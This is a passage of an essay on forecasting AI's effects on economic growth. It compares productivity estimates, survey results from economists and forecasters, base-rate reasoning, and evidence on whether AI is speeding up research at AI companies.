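Estimates published in 2026 are no closer together. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic, using records of what people do with Claude, estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic used the same kind of task-based accounting as Acemoglu. In a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist expected GDP growth only slightly above the usual projections.

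Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The table compares them with Acemoglu's estimate.

| | Acemoglu, after ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving in labour cost on that work | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
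| Gain in GDP | 0.9–1.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The progress Acemoglu forecasts over a decade is almost the same as what the modest scenario reaches by 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by then.

The gain in TFP is about 19 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Almost all of the difference comes from assumptions about work that people already do: how much of it AI can perform, how often they will use AI for it, and how much they will save. None of it comes from new products. Adding the 1% from the household example would more than double the modest scenario's benefit but raise the extreme scenario's by less than a tenth. Over the next few years, then, a forecaster can make a larger error by misjudging AI's effect on familiar tasks than by failing to imagine new ones. The pessimists Pagano and Sbracia describe made the first kind of mistake.

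## Whether the argument applies to AI, an innovation already foreseen

People have been predicting an AI revolution for years, but a simple count shows that this doesn't mean AI won't be transformative. The unforeseen-innovation argument can seem to count against AI because, if transformative innovations come as a surprise, one that was predicted seems ruled out.

### Why publicity is a good sign but a weak one

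Suppose that 1,000 new technologies appear and 10 of them eventually transform the economy. Commentators publicly predict great things for 50 of the 1,000, and 3 of those 50 are among the 10.

| | Transformative | Not transformative | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 touted technologies | 3 | 47 | 6% |
| 950 other technologies | 7 | 943 | 0.7% |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

The commentators missed seven of the ten transformative technologies, so most did come as a surprise. Still, a touted technology was about eight times as likely to succeed as one that nobody touted. The mistaken inference starts from the 70% of successes that the commentators missed, but the relevant figure for a technology they have already touted is the 6% of touted technologies that succeeded.

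Commentators need very little skill for publicity to be a good sign. If they had spotted only one of the ten successes, 2% of the technologies they touted would have succeeded, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Publicity would be a bad sign only if they had spotted none. The real record is closer to the table. Funk found four large successes among 40 technologies that *Technology Review* had touted, although the magazine missed at least eight others.

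The claim that everybody foresees AI is also only partly true. People foresee many of its uses, but a growth forecast depends on the size of its effect. Estimates of that effect run from 0.1 percentage points a year to explosive growth, so most of them must be wrong. If AI turns out to be transformative, many economists will have failed to foresee how much it would affect growth.

The sceptic is right that 47 of the 50 touted technologies disappointed. Anyone who knows only that people are excited about a technology should give it a 6% chance of success. To justify a higher estimate, a forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes the 3 successes from the 47 disappointments. Suppose that after ten years, firms in most industries use all 3 successes and 3 of the disappointments. A touted technology that has spread this far then has a 50% chance of success. If 20 of the disappointments had spread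 as far, the chance would be only 13%. Wide use is therefore strong evidence of success only if few of the technologies that later disappoint become widely used.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) looked for early evidence about generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. They had little data on its effect on national productivity, so they asked instead which class of innovation it belongs to.

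The light bulb raised productivity by helping people see their work better and have fewer accidents. This was a level effect, so the extra growth stopped once nearly every workplace had electric light. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, prompted further inventions and new ways of arranging factories, which started new rounds of growth as the earlier ones faded. The compound microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention".

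Suppose a light bulb adds 5% to output over ten years. A dynamo adds the same 5% in its first decade, and its follow-on inventions add another 5% in each of the next four decades. After 50 years, the light bulb has raised output by 5% and the dynamo by 28%. Their effects on output are identical in the first decade, so a forecaster has to look for signs of follow-on inventions to tell them apart.

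Baily and colleagues expect a research tool like the microscope to bring a sustained increase in productivity growth, because it lowers the cost of research. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, a tool that doubles the speed of research also brings researchers to the harder problems sooner, and growth gradually falls back towards its old rate. The increase in growth lasts only if the tool keeps improving or ideas don't get harder to find.

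Baily and colleagues judge whether generative AI resembles the dynamo by the usual tests for a general purpose technology: wide adoption, follow-on innovation and continued improvement. To compare it with the microscope, they look at patents, what executives tell investors, and the questions people put to AI systems. They conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both.

They are more cautious about growth. They expect AI to raise the level of productivity, but say its contribution to growth will depend on how fast firms integrate it, and that firms were slow to integrate past technologies. They cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. AI might matter no more than earlier information technology, in which case extrapolating the existing growth trend would already account for it.

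A weakness of the tests is that scholars derived them from technologies that succeeded. Baily and colleagues list past general purpose technologies from the domestication of plants to the internet, and all of them succeeded. We don't know how many other technologies seemed to pass the same tests in their first years and then stalled. The test of continued improvement is especially hard to apply early, because it partly requires predicting the future. Airliner speeds, for example, rose for decades and then stopped rising.

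In a 2023 paper, Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements to try to reduce this problem. Employers have to hire people with the right skills before a technology can change their output, so advertisements can show its spread years before productivity statistics do. Suppose two technologies each appear in 1,000 advertisements, one almost entirely in banking and the other about 50 times in each of 20 industries. The second looks much more like a general purpose technology.

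The three economists compared several emerging technologies and found that machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's systems, and related data science tools were relatively likely to be general purpose technologies. Because they chose their candidates before the outcomes were known, later researchers can check how the other candidates turned out. But job advertisements show only what employers hope to do, and many firms may hire AI specialists and get little from them, as McKinsey's figure suggests.

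### What economists expect from AI

In their survey, Karger and colleagues asked about capabilities and economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They gave their overall forecasts, then said what they would expect under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

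| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; research that once took years, in months or days | 14% |

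The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
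| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is somewhat above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run and the 1.7% they project for the long run. The 3.5% growth that the economists forecast under rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies. That is a large gain, but 3.5% is still below the American average of about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

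The 3.5% forecast for GDP growth is lower than it would otherwise be because economists expect fewer people to work. Under rapid progress, they think the share of adults who have or want a job will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That alone would lower annual growth by about half a percentage point, so output per worker would rise faster than the GDP forecast implies.

A median can also hide an unlikely but enormous change. If a forecaster sees an 86% chance of 2.3% growth and a 14% chance of 10% growth, the median is 2.3% but the average is 3.4%. The economists did allow for extreme outcomes. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress and found a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4%.

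In a survey by Karger and colleagues, experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether transformative capabilities will arrive. Judging by the survey, two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 may still expect very different growth.

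The respondents may well have expected too little of the technology. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance. The weighted average forecast is about 2.5%. If the economist sees impressive new systems and raises that chance to 60%, the forecast rises only to 3.0%. For it to change much more, the economist would have to believe that rapid progress would bring much higher growth, such as 10%, and a list of new AI abilities isn't enough to show that.

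### Base rates taken from winners

Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason advanced AI would add so little to growth. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned ageing, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

Electrification, cars and personal computers all succeeded, so they can't show how likely a new technology is to succeed. Judging an average touted technology by them would be far too generous. The economists mainly used them to judge timing, where the direction of the bias is less clear. Electricity and computers are favourite examples partly because their slow effect on productivity puzzled economists. A technology that raised productivity quickly would have given historians less to explain, so the well-known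 cases may exaggerate the usual delay. But technologies that failed never raised productivity at all, and leaving them out makes delays look shorter.

The same comparison affects the size of the forecast. According to Karger and colleagues, the economists' forecasts imply that AI will raise TFP growth by 2030 about half as much as the computer boom arguably did in the late 1990s, and by 2050 about as much. The economists in effect expect AI to be another successful information technology, which is less optimistic than it sounds because AI is already in wide use. The forecast may be too low for AI that can do research, since computers in the 1990s only helped researchers.

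The record of total growth avoids this survivorship bias, and American GDP per person has grown by close to 2% a year for 150 years. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but it can't justify a forecast of near-zero risk of acceleration. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event from past trials, gives:

chance in the next decade = (past accelerations + 1) / (past decades + 2) = (0 + 1) / (15 + 2) ≈ 6%

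The rule treats the decades as interchangeable. Economists who think AI can take over research have a reason to reject that assumption, because none of the 15 decades had a technology that could do so. Those who think AI can't take over research have a reason to put the probability below 6%. The base rate is therefore a starting point, and the remaining disagreement is about what AI can do for invention.

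### Can AI speed up invention?

AI systems made major discoveries in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes how the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about focusing waves. The models found the proof on October 18, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day.

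AI can therefore find important ideas that experts had missed for decades. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, because a proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial, factory or customer. Checking the proof in this case took about a day, while a new drug can take years to test even if the idea for it came quickly. The discoveries are much better evidence of how fast AI can produce ideas than of how fast those ideas will reach the economy.

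AI research itself is closer to an industrial process, because it combines ideas with programming and expensive experiments. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

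The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

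The result nevertheless substantially changed some forecasts. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

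These dates are sensitive to METR's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a multiplicative scale, AI has multiplied the pace by 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. If the pace has risen only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives 1.3. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several simpler trends, most of which point to late 2027 or the first half of 2028. Agreement among these methods counts for less because several use information from the same company, including its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

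The group's own record includes errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but revisions this large suggest that the next report could move the dates by another year.

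Ege Erdil, who led the work on the GATE model, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) reported in late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities caused by AI improving itself. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both men think the risk is high enough that society needs a serious plan.

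Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within a year. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Forecasts like these will be better evidence of the two men's judgement than what either later says he expected.

Google reported a different experience from Anthropic's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration." The two companies may be at different stages. Another possible explanation is that AI can make parts of a project much faster without speeding up the whole project much.

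If programming takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project finishes 1.8 times as fast. If programming takes only a fifth of the time, the project finishes just 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI made programming instant, that second project would finish only 1.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the work that takes the other four-fifths of the time.

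Evidence from the software industry fits this pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. The 36% is illustrative, and some of the extra coding may instead have had little value. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that output would rise in line with coding would have greatly overestimated the increase.

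Bottlenecks can also move or disappear. If AI learns to design experiments, test software and find customers, the slow four-fifths will speed up too. Google's finding and the figures on software releases describe AI at a particular stage, so they don't rule out a later acceleration. METR's finding is the best evidence that one has begun, but it comes from a single software company whose staff know more about AI than almost anyone else, and a hospital or a building firm has more obstacles to remove.

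### Effects that are still unforeseen

Economists can already forecast some of AI's effects on familiar work. They can measure how often people use it, for which tasks, and how much time it saves, and update these figures every few months. Forecasts for the next two or three years could still be very wrong, but the reasons will mostly be visible in the data, so the argument that important innovations are hard to foresee adds little to such short-term forecasts.

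The argument applies much more to the products and industries that AI may make possible than to AI itself. Forecasters in 1900 who were right about the importance of electricity still couldn't have listed everything people would plug in. Similarly, we can know that AI will design drugs without knowing which ones will work, or what people will do with an extra decade of healthy life.

Leaving out unforeseen technologies normally matters most in long-range forecasts, but faster invention would make it matter sooner. If AI doubled the speed of research and firms adopted the results just as quickly, twenty years of new technology would arrive in ten, and a list of today's technologies would go out of date in half the time. So the more someone expects AI to speed up invention, the more reason they have to distrust a forecast that adds up only AI's visible uses.

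Obstacles can be unforeseen too. The economists in the Karger survey named energy, chips and data centres, which are easy to list because they already cause delays. Nobody can list the equivalent of the leaking leather seals that once kept aircraft designers from using retractable wheels. A forecaster who adds an allowance for unknown products should therefore also subtract an allowance for unknown obstacles. If the products might add between zero and one percentage point a year, and the obstacles might subtract between zero and 0.6, the midpoint of the forecast rises by only 0.2 points, while the range of possible outcomes widens by 1.6 points.

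Harms are harder to include because some can't be measured by a growth rate. Economists in the survey mentioned social unrest, many people leaving the workforce, and threats to human survival as possible drags on GDP under rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers would act as intended, and they call for pausing or slowing development. If governments take that advice, growth may fall short of the forecast even if the forecasters were right about the technology. Hansen's defenders could similarly say that federal spending had prevented the stagnation he predicted.
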